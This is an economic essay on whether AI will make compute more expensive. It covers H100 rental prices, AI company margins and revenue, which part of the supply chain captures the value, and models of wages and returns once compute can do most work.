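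If H100 rents rose 40 percent in a year while compute grew 2.5-fold, the rent formula implies that demand at an unchanged price grew 3.5-fold with η at 1. If k also fell 3.4-fold, demand must have grown about 5.5-fold with η at 0.5, but only 1.4-fold with η at 2. If k fell 8.7-fold and η is 2, demand must have shrunk by 44 percent. That surely didn't happen in a year when so many firms began using agents, so either η is below 2 or AI's efficiency at engineering is improving more slowly than its efficiency on benchmarks.

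Some of the new demand came from firms using AI for the first time or replacing people with it. Dwarkesh Patel's argument, however, requires the same chip to earn more when it runs a better model. The best evidence of this is that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, even though much better chips were on sale by then.

Chips and memory were in short supply, so the extra demand raised rents instead of simply bringing in more chips. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were about four and five times as high as a year earlier. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

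Costlier credit probably played a small direct part in the rise in rents. Five large cloud companies' capital spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so they would need to borrow more or use their savings. But on a $30,000 chip rented for 8,000 hours a year, each extra percentage point of interest costs less than 4 cents an hour. Five points would add 19 cents, compared with the 65-cent rise in H100 contract prices. Costlier credit also doesn't reduce the number of chips already running. Credit could matter more if lenders refused to finance new data centres at all.

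Hoarding is harder to measure. SemiAnalysis reports that customers with on-demand chips wouldn't give them up and that cloud companies bought hardware early because they expected prices to rise. Both behaviors make a shortage worse. But a customer who leaves an H100 idle at $2.35 an hour wastes over $20,000 a year, and some customers were subletting parts of their clusters, so it's unlikely that many chips sat idle. AI companies also kept chips off the market by renewing contracts for chips they were using, but that is ordinary demand, not hoarding.

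Long contracts make the rental market more sensitive to all of these causes, because renters without a long contract compete for the remaining chips. A modest increase in total demand can then cause a large rise in the one-year price.

### How far rents are from a fifteenfold rise

Patel's $28.50 an hour was 15 times the spot price he started from, but the H100 contract price rose to only 1.4 times its October 2025 level by March 2026. Even November's $2.95 is well below the early peak of over $8, which came when AI models could do far less engineering.

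Patel discusses a world in which AI has automated software engineering by 2028 and compute costs 15 times as much. To reach that level, the rent would still have to rise almost tenfold from $2.95, which would take nearly seven years at 40 percent a year. To reach it by the end of 2028, rents would have to nearly triple every year.

Total spending is a further obstacle to rents that high. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would exceed 300 million by the end of 2028. Renting them all at $250,000 each a year would cost about $78 trillion annually, well over half of what the world now produces. Even if growth slowed to 1.7-fold in 2028, the annual rent would exceed $50 trillion. For rents to reach Patel's level that soon across the market, AI would have to enlarge the economy enormously or chip supply would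 have to grow much more slowly than it has.

His calculation still works as an estimate of what the first chips able to replace an engineer could earn while such chips are scarce. The slow rise in rents so far isn't strong evidence against his estimate, because no model yet does an engineer's whole job.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

Predictions of lasting scarcity have a poor record, as Patel acknowledges. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to exhaust the world's resources, bet the economist Julian Simon that the price of five metals would rise by 1990. Simon expected high prices to lead people to find new deposits, use less metal and switch to substitutes. Ehrlich lost because the metals became cheaper after adjusting for inflation, though he would have won in some other decades.

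Patel guesses that compute is different because its supply responds less to price and because other things can't easily replace it. The first reason is convincing for the next few years, since a memory factory takes two years to build and ASML can't quickly double its output. It is less convincing over ten years, the length of the original bet. Patel expects compute to become cheap eventually, when robots can turn sand and copper into computers.

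The second reason is doubtful, because better software is a substitute for chips. Even the low estimate for AI has the computing power needed for a given job falling by more than two thirds in a year, and few users of copper have cut their needs that quickly. But greater efficiency doesn't lower the rent if η is above 1.

The result of a similar bet on compute would also depend on what it measured. A bet that the rent of an H100 would rise between October 2025 and March 2026 would have won. Over recent years, a bet that the purchase price of a given amount of computing would fall would have won, and a bet that the cost of a given benchmark score would fall would have won even more easily. An engineer competing with AI should care most about the cost of a given benchmark score, and a chip owner about the rent.

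### Gluts and ageing chips

The early fall in H100 rents is the best argument that high rents won't last. Rents dropped by about three quarters, from over $8 to $2.10, even as AI use grew rapidly. Supply grew faster still, with sales of AI computing power rising about sixfold in 2023.

The memory industry shows how shortages and gluts can cause each other. Low prices and losses in 2023 discouraged manufacturers from building factories, which led to the shortage of 2026. High prices have now led them to build again, and many of the new factories will open at about the same time. If demand for AI has grown more slowly than expected by then, prices could fall sharply. For example, if compute grows 2.5-fold in a year and demand only twofold, with k unchanged, the rent falls by 20 percent with η at 1 and by 36 percent with η at 0.5. Owners would keep renting out chips they had already paid for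 as long as the rent covered running costs, so the rent could fall well below what a new chip has to earn.

A chip's owner has to recover the purchase price before better chips make it obsolete. Accountants spread that price over the chip's expected useful life, a practice called depreciation. A $30,000 chip rented for 8,000 hours a year costs about 63 cents an hour in depreciation over six years and $1.25 over three. Cloud companies typically assume five or six years, while critics such as the investor Michael Burry argue for three or less.

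Mihir Kshirsagar, who wrote Princeton CITP's analysis, sides with the critics. Owners say they can move old chips from training models to running them and then to less demanding work. Kshirsagar replies that too few buyers want old chips, that new generations arrive before the market has absorbed the previous ones, and that H100 rents had fallen to little more than running costs. Old chips also use more electricity for the same work, so an owner whose data centre has limited power might replace a working H100 with a newer chip that would earn far more from the same electricity.

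The claim about running costs looks wrong, because Dylan Patel's figure of $1.40 per H100-hour includes the purchase price. A rent of $2.10 therefore leaves a gross margin of about a third. Rents then rose in 2026, although Kshirsagar's argument implied that they would keep falling. Some customers signed H100 contracts that run through 2028, so many of those chips would earn rent for at least four years.

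But these contracts date from a severe shortage, when chips can stay in use longer than they would in a glut. Epoch AI found that about four years after its introduction, a generation of Nvidia chips tends to make up less than half of the total computing power of Nvidia chips. If newer chips became plentiful, an H100 might rent for only the $0.70 an hour that Dylan Patel calculated for 2027, which is half of what it costs to own and run.

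## Who collects the value: chip makers, AI companies or users

A reader of Dwarkesh Patel's essay objected that it confuses value with price. A chip that does an engineer's job may produce $250,000 of work a year, but it will rent for that much only if its owner can claim all of it. If several AI companies offer equally good AI engineers and can get all the chips they want, they will undercut each other until customers pay little more than the cost of running the chips. The work would be just as useful, but users would get the gain.

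Patel's figure is therefore the most a chip could earn. The owner's share depends on which part of the supply chain is hardest to replace.

### One hour of AI engineering

Suppose an hour of AI engineering is worth $125 to a customer and takes one chip-hour. For each hour it runs, the chip costs the factory 20 cents to make, and it costs another 30 cents to design and 50 cents to house and power. The AI company spends another $1 on its model and staff. These invented costs add up to $2, which leaves $123 for someone to collect. The table shows what each business receives for the hour when one of them can't keep up with demand.

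| Scarce link | Chip factory receives | Chip designer receives | Data centre receives (the rent) | Customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.20 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| AI company | $0.20 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $125.00 |
| Data centre | $0.20 | $0.50 | $124.00 | $125.00 |
| Chip designer | $0.20 | $123.50 | $124.00 | $125.00 |
| Chip factory | $123.20 | $123.50 | $124.00 | $125.00 |

If nothing is scarce, companies keep adding AI engineers until the last hour of work is worth $2, and customers keep the gain on every hour worth more than that. If only one company has a good enough model, that company collects the $123 and the chip still rents for $1.

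Patel's high rent appears only when data centres, chip designs or factories are scarce. But if factories are the bottleneck, new chips become so expensive that data centres earn more only on the chips they already own.

Human engineers compete with the price the customer pays, so it makes little difference to them which business collects the money.

### Where the money has gone so far

In practice, several links can be scarce at once, and the division of value changes quickly. According to *AI Value Capture*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), suppliers of chips, power and memory took the profits from 2023 to 2025, while AI companies earned little or nothing on what they sold. Then agents became useful enough that customers paid much more for each chip's output. In the first months of 2026, Anthropic's gross margin on serving customers, the share of revenue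 left after paying for computing, rose from 38 percent to over 70 percent.

Memory makers raised their prices about sixfold in a year. Nvidia and TSMC barely raised theirs, though their products are at least as hard to replace. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a data centre has to rent out Nvidia's Rubin chip for at least $4.92 an hour over five years to earn its usual return, while customers would pay up to $12.25 before an older GB300 became a better deal. Nvidia could claim much of the $7.33 difference by charging more for the chip. It may be keeping prices down to avoid attention from competition regulators and to stop customers from switching to other suppliers. The $12.25 figure is less certain than the $4.92 because it depends on GB300 rents, which would probably fall if Rubin chips became plentiful.

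Nishball and colleagues write that AI companies now capture "all the value", but also describe users getting work worth thousands of dollars for a few dollars of tokens. Their co-author Dylan Patel later said most of the value goes to users. SemiAnalysis spends about 30 percent as much on tokens as on its employees. It says it would pay $150 per million input tokens for a faster version of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had announced at $25. This suggests some customers pay far less than AI is worth to them. But SemiAnalysis is an unusually enthusiastic customer, and nobody has measured the gain across all users.

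### Ten times the revenue from three times the compute

Dwarkesh Patel approaches the question through the AI companies' accounts. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year while its compute only tripled, so each unit of compute must have brought in about 3.3 times as much revenue. There are three possible sources for that increase, which a simple identity makes clear:

revenue = K · f · r / (1 − m)

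The company uses K chips. A fraction f of them serve customers, and the rest do research and training. The average rent is r, and the gross margin on serving customers is m. If K triples and revenue grows tenfold, at least one of f, r and m has to rise.

| Source of extra revenue | Change | Multiplies revenue by |
|---|---|---|
| Wider margins, according to Nishball and colleagues | 38% to 70% | 2.1 |
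| Wider margins, according to Patel | 40% to 80% | 3.0 |
| More expensive compute | Rents up 40% | 1.4 |
| Larger share of chips serving customers | 25% to 50% | 2.0 |

Patel's own figures multiply to 8.4, far more than he needs. But his 80 percent margin is for Anthropic's Fable model, not the whole company, and the rise he uses in the share of chips serving customers is OpenAI's and probably took about two years. With the lower margin estimate and a 40 percent rise in rents, revenue per unit of compute grows 2.9-fold, and the share of chips serving customers would need to rise by only about 15 percent.

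Anthropic's accounts, which it published in the autumn of 2026 before selling shares to the public, allow a better check. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, reports that revenue in the first nine months of the year was 13 times as high as a year earlier, while spending on compute and infrastructure was 4.3 times as high. If the amount of compute tripled, its average price rose by about 43 percent, close to the rise in H100 rents. The match could be partly luck, since the tripling of compute is a rough figure. Revenue per dollar of compute spending also roughly tripled, which a rise in margins from 40 to 80 percent would explain on its own.

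### What a megawatt earns

Data centre operators often measure compute by the electricity it uses. Dylan Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, estimates that a megawatt of compute usually costs $10 million to $15 million a year. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt, which implies a gross margin of 70 to 80 percent.

Chip owners have begun to take more of the revenue from computing power. SpaceX built data centres before it had tenants for them, then rented out capacity for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. A company that earns $50 million per megawatt and pays $40 million in rent has a margin of only 20 percent.

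The top SpaceX price corresponds to Google's reported deal, at about $11.20 per Blackwell chip-hour. At the same conversion rate, ordinary compute costs about $2.80 to $4.20 per chip-hour, and Anthropic's best revenue is about $14. The $14 is half of the $28.50 Dwarkesh Patel calculated for an H100, even though a Blackwell is a much better chip.

When compute is short, an AI company should be willing to pay almost as much for one more chip as it expects that chip to earn. Its average margin can stay wide while old contracts last, but its margin on new compute shrinks. Dylan Patel expects this to spread slowly. He thinks most compute will still rent for less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027, because most builders need a signed customer before they can borrow the money to build.

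Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 fits this pattern. Its revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, while its compute costs rose from $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion. Each extra dollar spent on compute came with $1.27 of extra revenue, compared with an average of $2.07 of revenue per dollar of compute the quarter before. Some of the new compute may have gone to research that hasn't earned anything yet.

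Expensive compute only partly explains Anthropic's return to an operating loss in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Rijo (2026) blames compute in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, but 吕 reports that Anthropic also recorded a non-cash expense of about $2 billion for matching donations. Without that expense, the company would have made roughly $1.4 billion, or about 8 percent of revenue, the same share as in the second quarter.

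### Serving customers or doing research

It is less clear whether AI companies are using a larger share of their chips to serve customers. Dwarkesh Patel thinks the share has risen to half or more. Dylan Patel puts it at about 40 percent and says it has started to fall, because research on the next model is worth more to the companies than today's sales. He points out that Anthropic kept adding compute each month while its monthly revenue gains levelled off, so more of the new compute must have gone to research.

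That doesn't follow, because the same thing would happen if demand weakened or prices fell. Anthropic did have trouble with demand that summer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the company's slower growth partly to customers' dislike of several of its models and to stronger competition from OpenAI.

Anthropic's accounts alone don't show which estimate of its gross margin is right. If 40 percent of its second-quarter compute spending went to serving customers, which is Dylan Patel's figure, the margin was about 81 percent, close to Dwarkesh Patel's estimate. If the share was 60 percent, the margin was 71 percent, which fits Nishball and colleagues' figure just as well.

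### Growth has slowed

Dwarkesh Patel assumed, rather than forecast, another tenfold rise in revenue. If that happened while compute tripled, wider margins alone couldn't explain it. At an 80 percent margin, compute costs 20 cents per dollar of revenue, and if its price stayed the same, that would have to fall to 6 cents. He considers a 94 percent margin implausible, so he expects compute to become much more expensive instead.

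Recent revenue makes the assumption look doubtful. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July (Reuters, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026) and reached about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). That is nine times the level at the start of the year, but growth over the last three months was equivalent to only 2.4-fold a year. If revenue kept growing at that rate while compute kept tripling each year, revenue per unit of compute would fall by about 20 percent a year.

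OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). That is a short period, and a much better model could restart rapid growth. But for now, revenue growth no longer means compute has to get more expensive.

Wide gross margins haven't made the AI companies very profitable either. In the third quarter, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $10.9 billion, according to TechnoEdge's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). Together, OpenAI and Anthropic took in $27 billion and lost about $11.5 billion. They pay much of their revenue to chip owners for the computing power they use in research.

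Chip owners have also secured much of their future income. Anthropic has agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 70 percent of the company's main infrastructure agreements, by value, cannot be cancelled. If AI engineering became cheap, Anthropic would still owe the agreed rent, and its investors would bear much of the loss.

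### The cost of turning a customer away

An AI company may not sell AI engineers cheaply, even if an old contract lets it pay far less for a chip than the chip could earn. In Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that the cost that matters is opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use. When every chip is busy, serving one customer means not serving another, even though the extra cost of one more answer is tiny because the company runs its chips all the time anyway.

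Suppose a company pays $3 for a chip-hour that one customer would pay $14 to use. Selling the hour to a second customer for $5 would make a $2 profit, but bring in $9 less than selling it to the first. The second customer therefore has to offer more than $14, however little the company pays for the hour.

Microsoft faced this choice in early 2026. Its chief financial officer said growth at Azure, its cloud business, would have exceeded 40 percent if all the newly installed chips had gone to Azure customers. Microsoft used some of them for its own software and research instead. Anthropic said it limited access to Mythos because of security risks, but Thompson suspects that a shortage of compute was another reason.

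Competition between AI companies therefore does less to lower prices for users while compute is short, since a company with no spare chips gains little by undercutting its rivals. Thompson expects this to change once models are good enough for most purposes and there are enough chips to run them, but he thinks that is a long way off.

### Why expensive chips may favour the best model

Dwarkesh Patel argues that expensive compute would help the company with the best model because of the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same cost to a good product and a poor one makes the good one relatively cheaper.

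Suppose two models each need one chip-hour for a task, and their makers charge $4 on top of the chip rental for the better model and $1 for the weaker one. When a chip rents for $2 an hour, the task costs $6 with the better model and $3 with the weaker one. At $20 an hour, it costs $24 and $21, so the better model goes from costing twice as much to costing 14 percent more. A customer with many tasks who thinks one good answer is worth one and a half weak ones would switch to the better model. But the difference is still $3, so a customer who needs a single answer and would pay only $2 extra for quality has no reason to switch.

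The effect depends on both models needing the same amount of compute. In Patel's example, however, the weaker model uses more tokens to get the same result, which supports a simpler argument. If the efficient model needs one chip-hour for a task and its rival needs two, the efficient one saves $2 when chips rent for $2 an hour and $20 when they rent for $20. Its maker can charge up to that much extra.

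Patel concludes that the best company could charge much higher margins, which is right in dollars but not as a percentage. If the rival sells at cost, the company with the more efficient model can charge at most $4 for work that takes $2 of compute, or $40 for work that takes $20. The margin is 50 percent in both cases, and only a larger lead in efficiency would raise it.

The Alchian–Allen effect can even reduce the margin as a percentage of the price. If a customer values one good answer as much as one and a half weak ones, the better model's maker can charge at most $4.50 at the low rent and $31.50 at the high one. The maker's margin over the rent rises from $2.50 to $11.50, but falls from 56 to 37 percent of the price. More expensive compute raises r in the revenue identity but does not necessarily raise m.

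### Cheap models need chips too

Several readers replied that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would keep prices down. These models also need chips, so expensive compute raises their cost too. Their users do avoid the AI company's markup, which can be $35 million or more per megawatt at Anthropic's best revenue.

Open-weight models can lower AI companies' margins and support chip rents at the same time. Dylan Patel says that almost anyone could rent a rack of Nvidia chips, download the Chinese model Kimi and sell its output for more than the cost of the compute. As long as that is true, chip owners have other customers if the leading AI companies won't pay more. Stratechery similarly argues that the leading companies have to compete with open models for chips as well as for customers.

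In May 2026, Nishball and colleagues argued that open models were putting little pressure on prices. Kimi K2.6 cost $0.95 per million input tokens and Claude Opus cost $5, yet customers kept paying for Opus because it was better at real work. They also argued that no leading company had enough compute to serve the whole market, so the leaders had no need to undercut each other on price and shrink their margins.

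The second argument now looks weak. OpenAI still cut its prices in July, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits "aggressive price cuts" as one reason the company recovered while Anthropic's growth slowed. More efficient software may have made some of those cuts possible, but users benefited even though compute was short.

Small models could limit prices in the same way. One reader suggested that ten copies of a cheap model might be a better use of chips than one copy of the best model. Another replied that on some tasks a thousand copies of the cheap model would all fail. If the cheap model costs $1 a try and succeeds one time in five, a correct answer costs $5 on average. With a model that costs $10 a try and succeeds nine times in ten, a correct answer costs about $11. The cheap model is the better choice if the customer can easily tell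 when an answer is right, but not if checking each failure takes an engineer an hour, or if the cheap model never succeeds.

Patel also expects expensive chips to price out uses such as short AI-generated videos. A reader replied that the compute needed for a given quality is falling faster than chip rents are likely to rise. At the low estimate of 3.4-fold a year, the compute needed would fall almost twelvefold in two years. If rents rose tenfold over the same period, videos of today's quality would cost slightly less than they do now, although better ones might not.

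### Whether AI engineers will erode Nvidia's advantage

Nvidia's market position depends partly on CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. Moving a large program to another company's chips takes a lot of skilled engineering, which discourages customers from switching. If AI engineers could do that work cheaply, Nvidia might lose much of its power to charge high prices, and data centres could buy from whoever offered the best deal.

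Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, disagrees. He argues that AI will make it cheaper to match today's software, but that the best software will keep improving because a larger market makes each improvement worth more. He compares this with web browsers. Matching a browser from the 2000s now takes less than a thousandth of the developer hours it took then, yet Google spends far more on Chrome than companies spent on browsers in that decade.

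Better software can bring large gains. In tests that Nishball and colleagues describe, three software improvements together raised the output of the same B300 chip from about 1,000 to 14,000 tokens a second. Companies will keep paying for gains of that size even if engineering gets much cheaper.

But this doesn't mean that Nvidia will be the company that makes them. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and have the same reason to improve their software. Anthropic already uses both companies' chips, and OpenAI is developing its own. Besiroglu himself isn't optimistic about Nvidia's long-term future, partly because its largest customers are trying to replace it.

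A weaker Nvidia wouldn't necessarily make compute cheaper. Google and Amazon are also short of advanced factory capacity and memory for their chips. If AI engineers made all these chips interchangeable while the factories were full, more designers would bid for the same wafers, and TSMC and the memory makers could collect the profit Nvidia lost. Users would benefit only once there were enough factories to make more chips.

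## When compute can do almost all work

If AI could do nearly every job, not just engineering, chip owners could always switch their chips to whatever work paid best. How much they earned per chip would then depend on whether anything besides compute was still scarce.

### An economy that runs on compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do any job, given enough compute. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that it has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price rises without limit if it doesn't. Restrepo thinks this likely includes producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Other work is supplementary and can stay at its present level without becoming ever more expensive. As examples, he suggests hospitality, literature and perhaps the work of academic economists.

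He proves that compute eventually does all types of bottleneck work. If only people did one type, the amount of that work would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew. The work would become more valuable until it was worth using chips to do it.

A small example shows what happens to pay and to the return on compute. Suppose an economy needs software and food, and its output is the square root of the two quantities multiplied together. It has 100 workers and Q units of compute. One unit of compute can replace one worker in software, but replacing a farmer takes four units. While AI can do only the software, all 100 people farm and output is

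Y = √(Q × 100)

Here compute and labour multiply each other, so more compute makes each farmer more valuable. Once AI can farm too, and there is enough compute to make that worthwhile, output becomes

Y = ¼ (Q + 4 × 100)

Now compute and labour simply add up, and each farmer counts as four units of compute.

| Compute (Q) | Wage, AI can't farm | Return per unit of compute, AI can't farm | Wage, AI can farm | Return per unit of compute, AI can farm | Total income of compute, AI can farm | Labour's share of income, AI can farm |
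|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 | 50% |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 100 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 3.16 | 0.079 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 40,000 | 10.00 | 0.025 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 10,000 | 1% |

Up to 400 units of compute, replacing a farmer with AI costs at least as much as paying the farmer, so AI stays in software. Beyond that point, extra compute can go to whichever kind of work is in short supply, so the return on each unit stops falling and remains constant. The total income from compute then grows without limit as more compute is added.

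Restrepo's general result has the same form:

Y = A · (Q + Σ CEU(s) · H(s)) + N

A is the output that one more unit of compute adds, and H(s) is the number of people with skill s. CEU(s), short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replace one person with skill s in the most demanding work they can do. N is the output of people whose best work is supplementary and not worth automating. The price of compute settles at A, and wages settle at A · CEU(s), or below that for the people whose output is counted in N. If those people cost more than the compute that could replace them, firms would automate their work too.

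This is close to Zhu's ceiling on wages, except that the model also determines the rent, which Zhu took as given.

Labour's share of income tends to zero because compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. If replacing a person takes one H100, matching 8 billion people would take 400 times the AI compute that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, reaching that level would take a little over six years. Restrepo's upper estimate for the brain is about a thousand H100s, which would add seven years. Both estimates assume that AI can already do all the work and that growth in chip supply doesn't slow.

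### What keeps the return constant

The constant return follows from the strong assumptions that doubling every input doubles output, that compute can do all essential work, and that only compute and labour are scarce. Restrepo includes physical work by assuming that computers can control machines and, where necessary, by counting energy as part of compute. He also assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch, for example in therapy.

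The return on each calculation would stay constant, so an H100 would keep earning the same amount in real terms, while a new chip that did twice as many calculations would earn twice as much.

The return may also fall for years before it settles. If AI can already do a job but compute is too scarce to use for it, Restrepo finds that the value of compute declines steadily towards A while total wages rise. If compute is plentiful and AI's abilities are the limit, the value of compute can jump whenever AI learns a new job. In the example, if AI learns to farm when there are 4,000 units of compute, the return on each unit rises from 0.079 to 0.25 and the wage falls from 3.16 to 1. This is the long-run version of Dwarkesh Patel's claim that better models earn more from the same chips. But each job can cause such a jump only once, and eventually AI has no jobs left to learn.

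Even after that fall, the wage is twice the 0.50 that people would earn without computers. Restrepo proves that total wages can't end up below their pre-AI level. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy their work must be worth at least that much. Wages for some skills can still fall while others rise. The proof fails if the workers in the zone need land or energy that AI could use more profitably.

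In a second version of the model, AI also does research. Technology, Z, then multiplies all output and grows in proportion to Q<sup>1/β</sup>, where β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as knowledge grows. If β is 2, a hundredfold increase in compute makes technology ten times as productive. The return per unit of compute and the wage both rise tenfold, while the total income from compute rises a thousandfold. Wages therefore stagnate in the model only when technology stops improving, but labour's share of income tends to zero in both versions.

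### When machines and buildings can't keep up

Compute may need physical equipment that grows much more slowly. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into a physical sector, which acts on the world, and an intelligence sector, whose work needs no physical presence. A better recipe helps a cook, but someone still has to cook the meal. Total output is

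Y = [τ · P<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − τ) · I<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

P and I are the outputs of the physical and intelligence sectors, τ is the weight of the physical sector, and the elasticity of substitution between them is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Nobody has measured this elasticity. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, which is an estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing.

The next table gives the two sectors equal weight, keeps physical output fixed and assumes that intelligence grows in proportion to compute.

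| Intelligence, relative to the start | Total output, σ = 0.6 | Return per unit of intelligence, σ = 0.6 | Total income of intelligence, σ = 0.6 | Return per unit of intelligence, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 2.11 | 7.5% | 75% | 66% |
| 100 | 2.64 | 0.2% | 23% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 2.79 | 0.006% | 6% | 52% |

With σ at 0.6, output can never exceed 2.83 times its starting level, and compute's total income shrinks. Income goes instead to the owners of machines and buildings and to people who do physical work. With σ at 2, the return on compute levels off at half its starting value, much as in Restrepo's model, and compute's total income keeps growing.

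Displaced engineers would have to find physical work. In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, wages rise during the early stages of automation, then fall as people crowd into physical jobs. By one of their measures, only about 30 percent of American workers now do such jobs. Once AI has taken over all intelligence work, adding more AI raises wages again, but by less and less.

The best evidence for Kording and Marinescu's view is that AI is getting cheaper much faster than robots are. The price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, or roughly 5 percent a year, while they estimate that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months. Their evidence that intelligence has already begun to saturate is weaker. They note that information technology never added more than one percentage point a year to growth, and that generative AI saved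 American workers only 1.4 percent of their time in 2024. But these technologies could not do a whole job, so their effects are a poor guide to those of AI that can.

Unlike Restrepo's model, this one holds physical output, P, fixed. If AI could design, build and run robots, P would grow along with compute, and the return on compute might stop falling. Until AI can do that, holding P fixed is the better approximation.

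Ordinary capital can have a similar effect. The simple equation from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* that appeared earlier treated people and AI as perfect substitutes. The full model allows for any degree of substitution:

Y = K<sup>α</sup> · [H<sup>ρ</sup> + (φa)<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>(1−α)/ρ</sup>

As before, K is buildings and machines, H is human labour, and φa is the work AI capital does. Suppose people and AI start by doing equal amounts of work, α is one third, and AI capital grows tenfold while K and H stay the same.

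| Elasticity of substitution between people and AI | Wage | Rent on AI capital |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +28% | −60% |
| 5 | −19% | −49% |
| Perfect substitutes | −43% | −43% |

The rent falls in every row, but the wage falls only when the elasticity is above 1/α, which is 3 here. The model's main version uses an elasticity of 2, so it predicts that AI raises wages. Wages and rents fall together in an extreme case of the model, but that is the case that fits AI able to do everything people can.

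With perfect substitutes, as with immigration, the fall would disappear once buildings and machines had grown as much as total labour, which here means 5.5-fold. The faster builders could work, the sooner rents would recover.

### When problems are scarcer than chips

Compute can also become cheap because there isn't enough worthwhile work ready for it. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) develops this idea from a model by the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs.

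Suppose a solved problem is worth $100, AI solves 80 percent of the problems it attempts, and each attempt takes one chip-hour. An attempt is then worth $80 on average. If there are 1,000 problems an hour and only 900 chips, the owners of the problems bid the rent for a chip up to $80 an hour, and the right to work on a problem costs nothing. If there are 1,100 chips, some are idle, so chip owners undercut each other until the rent falls to zero, or in practice to the cost of running the chip. The $80 then goes to whoever controls the problems, such as a hospital with patients or a company with exclusive access to its customers' data.

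Entrepreneurs may respond by finding more problems. Let C be the cost of turning a vague need into a task that AI can attempt, which includes specifying the job, supplying the data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for. If z is the value of an attempt, the rent is

r = z − C, as long as C is less than z

If C is $30, entrepreneurs create tasks until all the chips are in use, and the rent is $50. If C is $90, nobody creates new tasks, and the surplus of chips reduces the rent to zero. The small manufacturer in Rutt's example, which couldn't say exactly what its new program should do, has a high C. AI might reduce that cost by interviewing the staff and testing the program itself.

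The rent collapses suddenly at 1,000 chips because every problem in the model is equally valuable. Real problems differ, so the rent would fall gradually as chips moved on to less valuable ones. The assumption of a constant C errs in the other direction, because it implies an unlimited supply of problems that are all as valuable as the last. A C slightly below z is enough to keep chips busy but not to make them profitable, since a C of $79 leaves a rent of only $1.

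The effect on workers depends on whether AI can work without them. If it can, and there are more chips than problems, people who know less than the AI lose their jobs, while those who know more handle the cases it can't solve. If every problem still needs a person, for example to take responsibility, human time is the scarce input, so all the income goes to people and none to chip owners. Garicano's example is radiology, where AI beat radiologists on some tests by 2017, but demand for radiologists and their pay are at record highs. Engineers would be in a similar position if laws or customers required a person to approve every piece of software, as long as one person couldn't approve the work of thousands of agents.

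### Comparative advantage

Many economists expect people to keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything, because of comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a job if having them do it means giving up less value elsewhere than having AI do it. In an example from *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024), a human doctor produces $200 of value in an hour, while the compute needed to replace the doctor could produce $1,000 in medicine or $2,000 in electrical engineering. The compute should therefore be used for engineering, and the human should do the medical work.

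The argument requires a limit on AI that doesn't also apply to people. Compute is such a limit, because people don't need any. Smith argues that the argument holds however much compute there is, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society demands more of AI's most valuable work, which keeps AI expensive to use for anything else.

Restrepo replies that this division of labour can't last if both kinds of work are essential. Engineering would grow with the number of chips, while medicine would stay limited by the number of doctors. Appointments would become more valuable until using compute for them paid as much as using it for engineering, and AI would then do both. The theory of comparative advantage allows this. When a very large country (here, the world's stock of chips) trades with a small one, it may produce both goods, and its costs then determine their relative price.

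Once AI does both jobs, Smith's doctor can earn at most a fifth of what the compute earns, because the doctor does a fifth as much work. The limit is $400 for the appointment if the compute earns $2,000, and $2 if it earns $10. The doctor's pay therefore depends on the value of compute, though comparative advantage helps explain which job the doctor does.

Smith expects the value of computing power to keep rising. In Restrepo's basic model it settles at a constant, but in his version with AI research it keeps rising, as Smith expects. Either outcome might not hold if land, machines or good problems run short.

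### When wages could fall below the cost of living

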